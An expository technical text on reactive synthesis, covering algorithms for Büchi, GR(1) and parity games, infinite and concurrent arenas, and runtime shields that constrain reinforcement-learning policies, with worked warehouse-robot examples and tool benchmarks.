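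*An O(n^2) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games* (Chatterjee and Henzinger, 2011) presents the first algorithm to get below this bound for arenas in general. It also removes positions from which the environment wins, but it looks for them in a hierarchy of partial graphs, so it can often find them without searching the whole arena. It runs in time of order n². On an arena with 10,000 positions and an edge between almost every pair, n·m is about 10¹² and n² is about 10⁸. When each position has only two or three exits, n·m is itself about n², so the improvement is small.

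Chatterjee and Henzinger's method can also update the ranks, instead of recomputing them from scratch, when a designer adds a series of moves for the agent or deletes a series of them. Each change takes time of order n on average.

If the agent has k recurring goals, adding a pointer to the next goal makes the arena k times as large, so the quadratic algorithm takes time of order k²·n². *Conditionally Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Büchi Games* gives an algorithm that handles the goals directly and takes time of order k·n².

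The same paper gives evidence that it will be hard to do much better. The evidence is conditional, because it rests on two widely believed conjectures about other problems:

- For arenas with many edges, a substantially faster algorithm of the usual combinatorial kind would also give a faster combinatorial method of multiplying matrices of zeros and ones, which researchers have long sought without success.
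- For arenas with few edges, beating the basic algorithm would give a way to decide whether a logical formula can be true that is substantially faster than trying all combinations of values. This holds even if each goal is a single position.

The adversary makes the problem hard. On sparse arenas where the number of goals grows in proportion to n, the lower bound for games is close to m². Without an adversary, the problem takes time proportional to m, and if chance replaces the adversary, m^1.5 is enough. The lower bound assumes that the number of goals grows with the arena, so it does not apply to a robot with five goals.

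### GR(1) and parity games

The algorithm for one recurring goal has two nested loops. The inner loop enlarges an attractor, and the outer loop shrinks the arena. Each loop stops when another pass would leave its set unchanged, so logicians call this a nested fixpoint. GR(1) specifications, in which the agent's goals depend on recurring assumptions, need a third loop inside these two. For each assumption, it finds positions where the agent can safely wait as long as the assumed condition is false.

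The blocked corridor shows what the third loop does. The specification was GF ¬A → GF (D ∨ E), and the forklift may stay at A. An ordinary attractor excludes A because the token can move from A back to A. The third loop includes A because each move from A either takes the token to B or D, from where the robot can continue, or leaves it at A, where ¬A is false. If the token stays at A forever, the assumption fails and the robot has met the specification. The outer loop then removes C and T, and then E, leaving D, A and B. Since the token can stay at A without its rank falling, the ranks no longer limit the gap between visits.

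On an arena with n vertices and m edges, the older algorithm for GR(1) takes time of order k₁·k₂·n·m, where k₁ is the number of assumptions and k₂ the number of goals. *Conditionally Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Büchi Games* improves this to k₁·k₂·n^2.5 for arenas with more than about n^1.5 edges. Five assumptions and ten goals multiply the running time by 50, but the size of the arena matters much more.

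Specifications in unrestricted temporal logic can be turned into parity games. In a parity game, each position has a whole number, and the agent wins a play if the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even. A recurring goal is the special case in which goal positions have the number 2 and all others have 1. If positions in the main aisle have the number 1 and all others have 0, the agent wins by staying out of the main aisle from some moment on. Memoryless strategies suffice in parity games too. Nobody knows whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time, but in 2017 Cristian Calude and four co-authors found an algorithm that is only slightly slower than polynomial.

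When the goal is written in temporal logic, the main difficulty is building the arena, because its size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The tool SemML therefore builds the arena piece by piece and keeps checking whether the part built so far is enough to decide the game. If the agent wins even when every unexplored position counts as lost, it wins the full game. A machine-learning model suggests which part to build next. A bad suggestion slows the search but cannot produce a wrong answer, because the game solver still has to find a winning strategy.

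### What the tools can solve

Developers of synthesis tools compare them every year in the competition SYNTCOMP. In 2025, the track for synthesis from temporal logic had 1,586 specifications. The tool ltlsynt won by solving 1,297 of them, and SemML solved 1,295. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop (2026), who develop SemML, say in *SemML 2.0* that new benchmarks had triggered a crash in their tool that was trivial to fix. They also ran four tools on nearly the same set, with 30 minutes for each specification. A tool could decide whether the specification was realizable, or produce a controller as a finite-state machine or a circuit.

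| Tool | Decided realizability | Produced a state machine | Produced a circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,391 | 1,375 |
| SemML 1.0 | 1,361 | not supported | 1,273 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,314 | 1,330 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,204 | 1,213 |

All four tools solved 924 of the 1,585 specifications in under ten seconds, and no tool solved any of another 128 within half an hour. Differences between the tools therefore come from the remaining third. Despite the doubly exponential worst case, tools can evidently solve most of the specifications that researchers have collected, but a designer cannot be sure that a new one will be easy to solve.

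One specification in the set describes a detector that may raise a signal only after all 27 of its clients have reported since the last signal. A suitable circuit needs one bit per client, but those 27 bits have about 134 million combinations, so listing them individually takes an algorithm far more work than writing the circuit by hand takes an engineer.

In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues use this difference. They give the specification to a large reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem before it answers, and have it write the circuit in a hardware description language. A model checker, a program that covers every possible execution of a design, then either proves the circuit correct or returns an execution that violates the specification. If the circuit fails, the language model receives this counterexample and tries again. The language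 model can also answer that the specification is unrealizable, in which case it writes a strategy for the environment, and the model checker verifies that too.

GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 of the 1,586 specifications at the first attempt and 1,467 after two rounds of corrections, 170 more than ltlsynt had solved in the competition. It also solved 92 more than the 1,375 for which SemML 2.0 produced circuits, although the two experiments used different machines and time limits. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 solved only 123. The benchmarks are public, so some of them may have been in a model's training data. Schmitt and colleagues removed names and comments from the specifications to avoid giving hints.

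Prior exposure would not weaken the guarantee for any single circuit, because the guarantee comes from the model checker. When the language model fails, however, the engineer learns nothing about whether a solution exists. A game solver with enough time and memory always determines whether one does.

### Infinite arenas

An arena is infinite if it includes a real-valued temperature or a counter with no upper limit. A theorem that Donald Martin proved in 1975 shows that one of the players still has a winning strategy from each position, and for recurring goals that strategy still needs no memory. But the gaps between visits to the goal may no longer have a limit, and the algorithm may never finish.

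Suppose that, after each visit to the depot, a dispatcher picks a whole number k and sends the robot to a shelf k moves away. The robot comes back every time, so it meets its recurring goal. But the dispatcher can pick 10, then 100, then 1,000, so no fixed number limits the number of moves between visits. This number can grow without limit even if only finitely many moves are available at each position, for example if each trip is one shelf longer than the last.

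The dispatcher also makes it impossible to compute the attractor one layer at a time. The shelf one move away joins in the first layer, the shelf two moves away in the second, and so on. The dispatcher's own position can join only after all the shelves have joined, which takes infinitely many layers, so the computation never reaches it. The proof by falling ranks still works, because mathematicians can assign this position the rank ω, the first ordinal number after all the whole numbers, and ordinals cannot decrease forever either.

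*Solving Infinite-State Games via Acceleration (Full Version)* (2023) presents a method that detects when repeating a step, such as lowering a counter by one, must eventually reach the target. It then adds all the positions concerned at once, so the computation finishes on some arenas where it would otherwise run forever. The paper also gives an example in which every attractor computation finishes but the outer loop still runs forever, and it proposes a way to accelerate that loop too.

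No algorithm can solve the game on every infinite arena. For any computer program, one can build an arena whose positions are the program's possible states, with a single move from each state to the next. If the program halts, the token moves to a goal position and stays there. The agent meets its recurring goal exactly when the program halts, so an algorithm that solved all such games would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

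Some cases remain solvable if the specification restricts how numbers are used. In *Predictable and Performant Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories via Functional Synthesis*, Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez (2024) study specifications with comparisons such as y > 1 or y ≤ x, each involving values from only one step. Their example relaxes the unrealizable game described earlier, in which the environment picks an integer x and the agent an integer y. When x is at least 2, the current y may equal x, whereas the earlier game required it to be smaller, so the agent can now win by always playing 2.

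The environment can choose infinitely many values of x, but the specification distinguishes only two cases, x < 2 and x ≥ 2. More generally, the method sorts the environment's inputs into finitely many classes according to which responses they leave open to the agent. It then solves a finite game over these classes and translates the result back into numbers. To find the classes, a computer must be able to decide formulas of the form "there are values such that, for all other values, …", which is possible for the integers with addition and comparison. The method cannot handle a specification that requires each y to exceed the previous one, because that compares values from different steps. For continuous physical systems, engineers usually construct a finite abstraction and solve the game on it.

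A design for an arbitrary number of clients raises the same difficulty. The arena is finite for each fixed number, but no algorithm can decide in general whether one design template works for all numbers. Schmitt and colleagues tried two language models on 57 such specifications, and each model found templates that passed the checks for 35 of them. The checks covered individual numbers of clients, up to the largest in the competition's set, so they don't guarantee that the templates work for larger numbers.

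### When both players move at once

All these results assume that the players take turns. If the robot and the forklift move simultaneously, neither may have a strategy that is sure to win. Suppose they approach a pair of parallel aisles from opposite ends. If they enter different aisles, the robot passes. If they enter the same one, both back out and try again. Any fixed rule for the robot fails against a forklift that happens to make the same choices. But if the robot tosses a coin each time, it passes with probability ½ per attempt and eventually gets through with probability 1. Strategies for simultaneous moves therefore have to include random choices, and the best available guarantee is often that the robot wins almost surely (with probability 1) rather than surely (in every possible play).

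Sometimes the agent can't guarantee winning with probability 1 but can get arbitrarily close. Suppose the robot waits at a crossing that the forklift will cross at most once. At each step, each of them either waits or goes. If both go at the same step, they collide and the robot is wrecked. If only one goes, the robot gets home, either because it has crossed or because the forklift is out of the way. No strategy gets the robot home with probability 1, because the forklift can wait forever if the robot never goes, and if the robot goes with positive probability at some step, the forklift can go at that step too. But a robot that goes with probability 0.01 at each step gets home with probability at least 0.99, and lowering the 0.01 towards 0 brings its chance of getting home closer to 1. Researchers call this limit-sure winning.

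If the robot must use such a crossing on every circuit and meets a new forklift each time, a constant risk of 1 percent per circuit would eventually wreck it. It can instead halve the risk each time, to 0.5 percent, 0.25 percent and so on, which keeps the total below 2 percent. But then it needs unlimited memory to count its circuits, and if the forklifts keep waiting, its average wait doubles each circuit, from 100 steps to 200, then 400.

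Chatterjee and Henzinger show that a computer can find both the almost-sure and the limit-sure positions in O(n²) time if the number of actions at each position stays below a fixed constant. They use an existing translation into a turn-based game. A designer who wants a sure guarantee can also assume that the environment sees the agent's choice before making its own. A strategy that wins under this assumption also wins when both move at once, but the assumption gives the environment an advantage it may not have. In the parallel aisles, a forklift that sees the robot's choice can block it every time.

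## Shields that only forbid actions

Solving the game gives the agent a strategy that is certain to reach the goal but may be poor in every other respect. The warehouse robot's winning strategy ignores energy use, while a policy trained by reinforcement learning can minimise it but comes without a proof. A shield lets an engineer use such a policy and still prove that the resulting behaviour meets a specification. It checks the policy's proposed actions at runtime and blocks or replaces some of them. Most shields enforce safety, for which forbidding actions is enough, but it usually isn't enough to guarantee a recurring goal.

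### From a safety game to a shield

In a safety game, the agent must avoid a given set of bad positions forever. The winning region is what remains after removing the environment's attractor of the bad positions, which is the set of all positions from which the environment can force the token into a bad one. At each agent position in the winning region, the shield allows exactly the moves that stay in the region. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) reports that this computation takes time on the order of the number of edges in the arena.

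In the warehouse, the bad position is the dead end T, and its attractor also contains C and E. This leaves D, A and B, which are exactly the positions from which the robot can guarantee its recurring goal. The robot chooses at D and B, so the shield needs five rules.

| Position | Proposed move | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| D | to A | allows |
| D | to C | forbids |
| B | wait at B | allows |
| B | to D | allows |
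| B | to E | forbids |

The shield forbids the move to E even though E is a goal position and is still two moves away from T. It has to act this early because the robot has no choice left after reaching E.

The positions in the arena must therefore contain everything that matters for the future. A car one metre from a wall is safe if it is parked, but not if it is moving fast. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) construct shields that enforce limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Speed depends on two consecutive locations, acceleration on three and jerk on four. They prove that a shield needs to remember only one location fewer than this, because the next move supplies the last one, and that in general remembering even fewer is not enough.

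### Shielding a learner

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted this construction to reinforcement learning. The method needs the safety rules and a coarse model of the environment, called an abstraction. The abstraction may leave out details irrelevant to safety, but it must include every behaviour the real environment can show. The method automatically combines the two into a safety game in which the environment chooses what the agent observes and the agent chooses an action.

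Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the inlet valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second whether it is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because closing it for three seconds could drain 3 litres. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in an unknown way, and the learner can look for the best level between these limits.

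Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. Any shield that guarantees safety in all such environments must therefore block the action too. But this holds only for the given abstraction. If the designer knew that the inflow never exceeds 1 litre per second, the limit for opening the valve could rise from 93 to 96 litres.

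The guarantee also depends on the abstraction. If the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the construction counts the game as won, and the shield allows every action from then on. A leak that drains 3 litres per second could therefore leave the tank unprotected.

### Before or after the agent chooses

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues call these "preemptive" and "post-posed" shields. A pre-shield works only with a learning algorithm that can restrict its choice to a list, whereas a post-shield works with any policy, including a finished one whose inner workings are unknown.

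When a post-shield replaces an unsafe action during training, the engineer has to decide how to score the action the agent proposed. Punishing the proposal teaches the agent to avoid it, but the final policy may still contain unsafe actions. If the proposal instead earns the reward of the replacement action, an unsafe proposal can be part of an optimal policy, because the shield always turns it into a safe action. In both cases, the shield therefore has to stay on after training.

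An agent can also submit several actions in order of preference, and the post-shield then carries out the first safe one. Learning algorithms that converge in an ordinary MDP still converge under a shield if the learner can observe the shield's internal state and the rule for choosing replacements never changes. They converge to the highest-reward policy that the shield allows.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on five small tasks.

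| Task | What the shield enforced | Time to compute it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9×9 grid | no crashes, no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | no violations, faster learning |
| Robot on a 15×9 grid | no crashes into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 s | no violations, faster learning |
| Simulated car | no crashes into walls | 2 s | never crashed, while the unshielded car still did at the end of training |
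| Atari game Seaquest | surface before oxygen runs out, but not too early without divers | not stated | no violations, same score |
| Water tank | the rules above | under 1 s | same optimal policy, found sooner |

On the 15×9 grid, the robots' task was to visit coloured regions in a given order. The shield did not enforce this task, so the robots had to learn it from the reward. Only the robot that submitted three ranked actions and received no punishment for unsafe ones found the best route.

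### What current tools offer

Nine years later, shielding is still uncommon in reinforcement learning research. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) attribute this to a lack of convenient software and the effort of modelling the environment. Their Python library, TempestPy, computes pre-shields and post-shields and connects them to Gymnasium, a standard interface for training environments. The user still has to supply a model of the environment in a specialised language, except for a collection of small grid worlds, some with random events or hostile agents, for which the software generates the model.

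TempestPy can also allow a limited amount of risk. For each action a in state s, it computes

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and p(s′) is the lowest probability of a later violation that any policy could achieve from s′. The shield allows an action if its risk is below or equal to a threshold. In one of their examples, the threshold is 5 percent and the risk covers the next 15 steps. If every action exceeds the threshold, the shield allows the least risky ones.

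This calculation assumes that the agent will be as careful as possible after the current action. But the agent can take another 5 percent risk at the next step, so the risk accumulates, as it did for the robot that had to cross the ramp on every circuit. For an agent that runs indefinitely, the engineer can set the threshold to zero and remove the time limit, which turns the problem back into the safety game. When probabilities are unknown or the worst case matters, TempestPy also accepts models with an adversary.

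In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) extends shields to cases where observations arrive late, and tests shields in driving simulators.

### Why recurring goals have no most permissive strategy

A shield often allows a choice of several moves, so it corresponds to a strategy that returns a set of moves instead of a single one. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002), in *Permissive strategies*, compare such strategies by the plays they allow. One strategy is more permissive than another if it allows all of the other's plays and some more. If a fault temporarily prevents a controller from making one move, a permissive strategy may allow another. It also gives engineers more room to refine the controller later.

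Every safety game has a single most permissive winning strategy, which allows every move that stays in the winning region. This strategy wins because the region contains no bad positions. No winning strategy can allow more, because outside the region the environment can force the token into a bad position.

For a recurring goal, a winning strategy still cannot leave the winning region. But staying inside no longer guarantees success, because a play can remain there forever without visiting the goal. Bernet and colleagues prove that in any game with such a play, no winning strategy is the most permissive.

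In the warehouse, their argument starts from the rule "wait at B at most n times per visit, then drive to D". The robot wins with this rule for any n, and a higher n is always more permissive. A most permissive strategy would have to allow every play that any of these rules allows, so it would have to allow another wait at B however long the robot had already waited. But then it would also allow the robot to wait forever, so it would not be a winning strategy.

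By the same argument, forbidding actions is enough if every play inside the winning region meets the goal. On a finite arena, a computer can check this by deleting the goal positions from the region and confirming that the remaining positions contain no cycle. The warehouse fails this check because deleting D leaves A and B, and the robot can wait at B, which is a cycle. If the robot could not wait at B, there would be no cycle, and a shield that only forbids actions would bring it back to D after at most three moves.

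Researchers have therefore looked for weaker versions of "most permissive". Bernet and colleagues show that there is always a winning strategy that allows every play of every memoryless winning strategy, though this strategy may need counters. In *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games*, Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011) instead measure how many moves a strategy blocks on average, optionally giving some moves more weight. They show that deciding how permissive a strategy can be in this sense is in NP ∩ coNP, meaning that every "yes" or "no" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly.

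### A robot that waits forever

Suppose the warehouse designer relies on the five-rule shield to enforce the recurring goal and trains the robot only to save energy. Each move uses one unit of energy and waiting uses none. Once the robot is at B, the best policy is to wait there forever. The shield allows each wait because the robot could still drive to D at the next step. It never corrects the robot, and its log shows no violations, but the robot never returns to the depot.

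This problem can go unnoticed during training. Learning algorithms often explore by occasionally choosing a random action, as the grid robots of Alshiekh and colleagues did. If the warehouse robot does this in 10 percent of steps, choosing evenly between the two moves the shield allows at B, it leaves B with probability 0.05 per step. It then waits 20 steps on average and keeps returning to the depot with probability 1. When the engineer turns off exploration for deployment, the robot stays at B forever.

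Rewarding the robot for each visit to the depot would make waiting less attractive. But whether the robot keeps returning would then depend on the size of the reward and whether training succeeds, so the engineer would again have no proof that it will.

A more expressive specification language does not solve the problem either. Georgescu and colleagues build their shield from a GR(1) specification, which can contain recurring goals, and they call the method "liveness-preserving" in their paper's title. The shield overrides the policy only when an action would leave the winning region. They state in a proposition that the recurring goals remain achievable from every state the agent visits, but that the shield does not enforce them.

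This gap happens to do no harm in the mine pump example, because the safety rules alone make the pump clear high water as long as the assumptions about the mine hold. The warehouse has no rule that requires the robot to leave B. The designer could add a deadline for leaving B, which would turn the goal into a safety property.

### Shields that hand back control

An earlier kind of shield used a recurring goal, but only for its own behaviour. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) describes a shield for hardware designs that are too complex to verify. The shield corrects a design's output when it would break a safety rule, then has to return control to the design as soon as possible, because the design may have other useful properties that nobody wrote down.

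One example is a set of traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never have green at the same time, and both lights must be red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. Suppose the farm road has green and the faulty design switches both lights to green. The shield can leave only the farm road green or turn both lights red, but it cannot yet determine which the design should have done. It therefore tracks both possibilities until the design's later outputs rule one out.

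A shield is k-stabilizing if, after an error, it deviates from the design for at most k steps in a row. If the design makes a second error during this recovery, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, where it still enforces the safety rules but no longer limits its deviations. For the traffic light, k = 1 is enough if the shield turns both lights red. Bloem and colleagues also tried nine sets of rules for a bus arbiter. They found shields with k = 1 or 2 for six, in 0.1 to 242 seconds, and got no result for the other three within an hour.

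The basic method tries k = 1, then k = 2 and so on, and never ends if no value works. This can happen even with simple rules. Suppose a machine must choose one of two programs at the start and follow it forever, but its first command is garbled. The shield has to choose a program for it. If the machine then continues with the other one, the shield must overrule every later command because of that first error.

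Bloem and colleagues determine whether some finite k exists by turning recovery into a recurring goal in a game. The shield is the agent, the design is part of the environment, and the goal positions are those with no recovery in progress. A winning strategy ensures that every recovery ends, but does not by itself limit how long a recovery takes. The first could last 2 steps, the second 4, the third 8 and so on, and the shield would still meet its goal.

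A shield that behaved like this would need unlimited memory to track the growing delays. Bloem and colleagues avoid the problem by computing a memoryless strategy, which on a finite arena always limits the gap between visits to the goal. The computation also gives the limit, because a recovery can take at most as many steps as there are layers in the final attractor.

*Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer et al., 2019) describes a drone mission for which no k-stabilizing shield exists. The drone must leave a restricted zone within two steps, but its planner orders it to stay, so the shield sends it to a waypoint outside. The planner continues as if the drone were still in the zone and next orders it to a waypoint that it cannot reach directly. If the planner keeps changing the destination, the drone may never catch up.

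Their alternative, an admissible shield, guarantees the shortest possible recovery whenever it can guarantee one. When it cannot, it chooses corrections that allow a quick recovery if the planner cooperates, for instance by ordering the drone to circle at one waypoint until it catches up. It also handles further errors during recovery.

Humphrey and colleagues compute this shield in two stages. They first find the most permissive strategy for the safety rules, then solve the game for the recurring goal using only the moves this strategy allows. The second stage has to select particular moves, because a shield that could make any safe correction might overrule the planner forever, even when the planner cooperates.

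## Shields that enforce the return

A shield that only forbids unsafe moves lets the warehouse robot wait at B forever, because after any single wait the robot could still return to the depot. To guarantee the return, a shield must eventually make the robot leave B. The sooner the shield makes it leave, the more often the robot visits the depot and the more energy it uses.

### A budget of waits

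The simplest solution is to count waits. The shield keeps the five rules from the previous section but allows at most k waits in a row at B, after which it allows only the move to D. The robot needs one move to get from D to A and at most one more to reach B. It can then wait k times and must return with its next move, so it is back at the depot after at most 3 + k moves.

The budget replaces the recurring goal with a deadline, which is a safety property. A shield that only forbids moves can therefore enforce the deadline if the arena has k + 1 copies of B, one for each value of the counter. No value of k is the most permissive, so the designer still has to choose one.

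In a larger arena, after each visit to the goal, the shield can let the policy make any K ≥ 1 moves that stay in the winning region. The shield then chooses the moves itself, following the ranks of the winning strategy until the next visit. If r is the highest rank, this takes at most r more moves, so consecutive visits are at most K + r moves apart.

In the warehouse, a move uses one unit of energy and a wait uses none. Suppose the learned policy always waits at B and the forklift always sends the robot from A to B. Each circuit then uses 3 units in 3 + k steps, so the robot's energy use per step is proportional to how often it visits the depot. With k = 0, it uses one unit per step and visits the depot every third step. With k = 47, which just meets a deadline of 50 moves, it uses 0.06 units per step and visits the depot every fiftieth step.

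A designer could also let the budget double with each circuit, from 1 wait on the first to 2 on the second, 4 on the third and so on. The robot would still return infinitely often, and its average energy use would fall towards zero, as it would if the robot waited forever. But the gaps between returns would grow without limit, and so would the memory needed for the counter. An operator who cares about the average gap therefore needs to specify more than a recurring goal.

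With a fixed budget, the shield does nothing until the budget runs out, then overrides the policy completely. In an arena with several ways back to the goal, it would also pick one regardless of which one the policy would choose. A shield that works from a description of many winning strategies can leave more of these choices to the policy.

### Strategy templates

*Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* introduced such a description. A strategy template puts three kinds of conditions on the agent's moves:

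- The agent never uses an *unsafe* move.
- It uses a *co-live* move only finitely often.
- If a play infinitely often visits positions where moves of a *live group* start, it also uses moves of that group infinitely often. One move of the group is enough.

A template is winning if every strategy that follows it wins. For the warehouse, the unsafe moves are D to C and B to E, there are no co-live moves, and the only live group contains just the move from B to D.

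This template is winning because any play that starts in the winning region and follows it visits D infinitely often. The template forbids the unsafe moves, which are the only ways out of the region, so the play stays among D, A and B. If it visits B infinitely often, the live group brings it to D infinitely often. If it visits B only finitely often, it eventually alternates between D and A. Conversely, any play that stays in the region and visits D infinitely often satisfies the template, because the only way to leave B is the move to D. In this arena, the template therefore allows every way to win without leaving the region.

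Co-live moves are unnecessary for a single recurring goal, but other objectives need them. If a robot must eventually stay out of the main aisle for good, moves into the aisle are co-live, meaning the robot may make them at first but must stop at some point.

The proof that recurring goals have no most permissive strategy concerns strategies that list the allowed moves at each moment. The condition on a live group concerns the whole infinite play, so templates do not contradict the proof. This is also why a template alone cannot control a robot. The template requires the move from B to D again and again but does not determine when, so the shield needs a rule for choosing when to make it.

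### Raising the pressure step by step

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, propose a rule that acts gradually. The name stands for Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields. It applies to policies that give each possible action a probability, as many learned policies do, and it changes these probabilities according to what the agent has done so far. Let μ(a) be the policy's probability for action a in the current position. The shield first computes a new value for each action:

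- 0, if a is unsafe;
- μ(a) − γ · (number of times the agent has used a), if a is co-live;
- μ(a) + γ · (number of decisions at the live group's positions since the agent last used the group), if a belongs to a live group;
- μ(a), otherwise.

The enforcement parameter γ sets how quickly the pressure rises. The shield replaces negative values with zero and rescales the rest so they add up to 1. It then removes every action whose probability is at or below a threshold θ, rescales again, and draws an action at random according to the resulting probabilities.

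Suppose the warehouse policy at B waits with probability 0.95, goes to D with probability 0.04 and goes to E with probability 0.01. Let γ be 1 and θ be 0.05. The shield sets the value for E to zero. After j waits, the value for D is 0.04 + j and the value for waiting is still 0.95. Before the threshold applies, the probability of another wait is therefore

0.95 / (0.99 + j).

| Waits so far | Probability of waiting again | Probability of going to D |
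|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 18 | just above 0.05 | just below 0.95 |
| 19 | 0 | 1 |

On arrival at B, the threshold removes the move to D, because its probability is still only about 0.04, so the first wait is certain. After 19 waits, the threshold removes waiting instead. The robot is therefore back at the depot after at most 3 + 19 = 22 moves. The limit agrees with a general formula that Anand and colleagues prove for a single live group. Its counter never exceeds

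(1/θ − 1) / γ,

or 1 if that is larger. With these parameters the formula gives 19.

The robot almost never reaches the limit of 19 waits. It waits fewer than two times on average, and the probability of reaching the limit on a given visit to B is about 3 in 10¹⁸. With γ = 0.01, it waits about ten times on average, but the limit rises to about 1,800. One can compare this with a budget of 19 waits and a shield that only forbids the move to E. The energy figures again assume that the forklift always sends the robot from A to B.

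| Shield at B | Average number of waits | Longest possible gap | Energy per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids only the move to E | 24 | no limit | 0.11 |
| Budget of 19 waits | 13 | 22 moves | 0.19 |
| STARs, γ = 0.01 | 10 | about 1,800 moves | 0.23 |
| STARs, γ = 1 | 1.7 | 22 moves | 0.64 |

In this small arena, the budget is the better way to enforce a deadline. It guarantees the same 22 moves as STARs with γ = 1 but changes the policy's behaviour much less. STARs are more useful if the operator cares mainly about how often the robot usually returns, or wants to change that frequency during operation, for example by raising γ when the battery is low and reducing it after charging.

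The difference between typical and worst cases grows with the length of the route. If the agent has to pass through several positions, each with its own live group, it may have to reach one position many times before it moves on to the next, and it may turn back from that one too. Anand and colleagues prove a lower limit on the frequency of visits, which shrinks by the same factor with each additional group. If that factor is 19, four more groups make the limit about 130,000 times smaller. A budget shield that takes over and follows the ranks avoids this, because its limit of K + r only adds the length of the route.

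### What the STARs theorems require

The main theorem guarantees that the shielded policy meets the objective if the template is winning, the play starts in the winning region, and the policy gives every available action a positive probability. A designer can meet the last condition by adding a small amount to each action's probability. This also prevents the policy from putting all its probability on an unsafe action, which would leave the shield with no action to allow.

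The designer can compute the template with a sure guarantee by treating chance as an adversary, or with an almost-sure guarantee by treating it as chance. A robot that has to pass the door that sticks with probability ½ has no sure template, but it has an almost-sure one in which trying the door is a live move. In both cases, the designer needs to know which transitions are possible but doesn't need to know their probabilities, because the exact values of positive probabilities do not affect almost-sure winning.

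Another theorem limits how much the shield changes the policy's behaviour. For any number of steps and tolerance ε, some sufficiently small γ and θ ensure that every possible beginning of that length loses less than ε of its original probability, provided that some continuation of it meets the objective. In the example at B, θ = 0.05 rules out an immediate return to D, which the original policy chose with probability 0.04. Because the parameters depend on the number of steps, the theorem does not imply that the two policies stay close forever, which would be impossible if the original policy had a negligible chance of leaving B.

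Anand and colleagues also prove that the shielded policy can earn almost as much reward as the original. For discounted rewards, which count less the later they arrive, this holds only if the whole arena is winning. A designer can easily meet this condition by using a safety shield during training to keep the learner inside the winning region. The guarantee for discounted rewards is less impressive than it sounds, because the shield can meet it by acting late. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards after the thousandth step count for less than a ten-thousandth of their value. An operator can therefore use a tiny γ for the first thousand steps and a large one afterwards.

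Average rewards count every step equally, so for a recurring goal the arena must also be strongly connected, meaning that some path leads from each position to every other. Suppose a robot earns its reward in one hall and must go through a one-way door to reach its charger in another. Once it has visited the charger, it can never return to the first hall, and no choice of γ can preserve its average reward. If the door opens both ways, the robot can make its trips to the charger so rare that they hardly affect the average.

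However, the recurring goal is almost trivial in a strongly connected arena without an adversary. Anand and colleagues point out that any policy that gives every action a fixed positive probability will visit every position there infinitely often with probability 1, even without a shield. The shield adds control over how often the agent reaches the goal. They prove that for a sure template, suitable parameters guarantee any frequency up to one visit per n steps, where n is the number of positions. But high frequencies need strong enforcement and near-optimal rewards need weak enforcement, so a single setting may not achieve both, even in an arena where both theorems hold.

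### Tests on grids, in a kitchen and on the Moon

Anand and colleagues measured how much reward is lost at a given frequency of visits, which the reward theorem does not show. They used 383 random grids with 5 to 13 cells per side. The reward region was close to the goal region in 194 grids and far from it, by 70 to 90 percent of the grid's side length, in the other 189. A robot first learned to maximise its average reward without knowing about the goal region. The researchers then added the shield and recorded rewards and visits over 100,000 steps.

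As γ increased, the robots visited the goal more often and their rewards fell further below the maximum. Both effects were stronger when the two regions were far apart. If the charger is far away, a designer therefore needs a smaller γ to keep the same share of the reward.

For comparison, Anand and colleagues also made the original policy more random without directing it towards the goal. At a similar average reward, robots using this naive method visited the goal much less often. Adding more randomness did not help much, because the robots spent the extra moves wandering over the whole grid.

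This comparison shows the value of directed pressure, but the naive method is a weak competitor. The software for the two closest earlier shields was not available, so the experiments don't show whether STARs outperform them. The experiments also did not include a budget shield, which is easy to build and would have been a more demanding test.

The conference version of *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) adds a test on much larger arenas in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen where two agents cook together. The shield made them keep producing soups that met additional requirements. The arenas had between 68,000 and 2.2 million positions. The shield is computed once, before the agents start work, and this took about an hour for arenas with millions of positions.

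They also give figures for a simulated lunar lander, an experiment that the 2025 version described only briefly. The landing pad is at a random location, and the lander had learned to touch down safely, but not necessarily on the pad. Its true state has eight continuous dimensions, including speed and angle, but the shield used only a 60 × 60 grid of positions and assumed that each action moves the lander by one cell.

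| Control | Landed on the pad (200 trials) | Average steps to land there |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| With a safety shield | 31% | 8,082 |
| With STARs | 87% | 4,650 |

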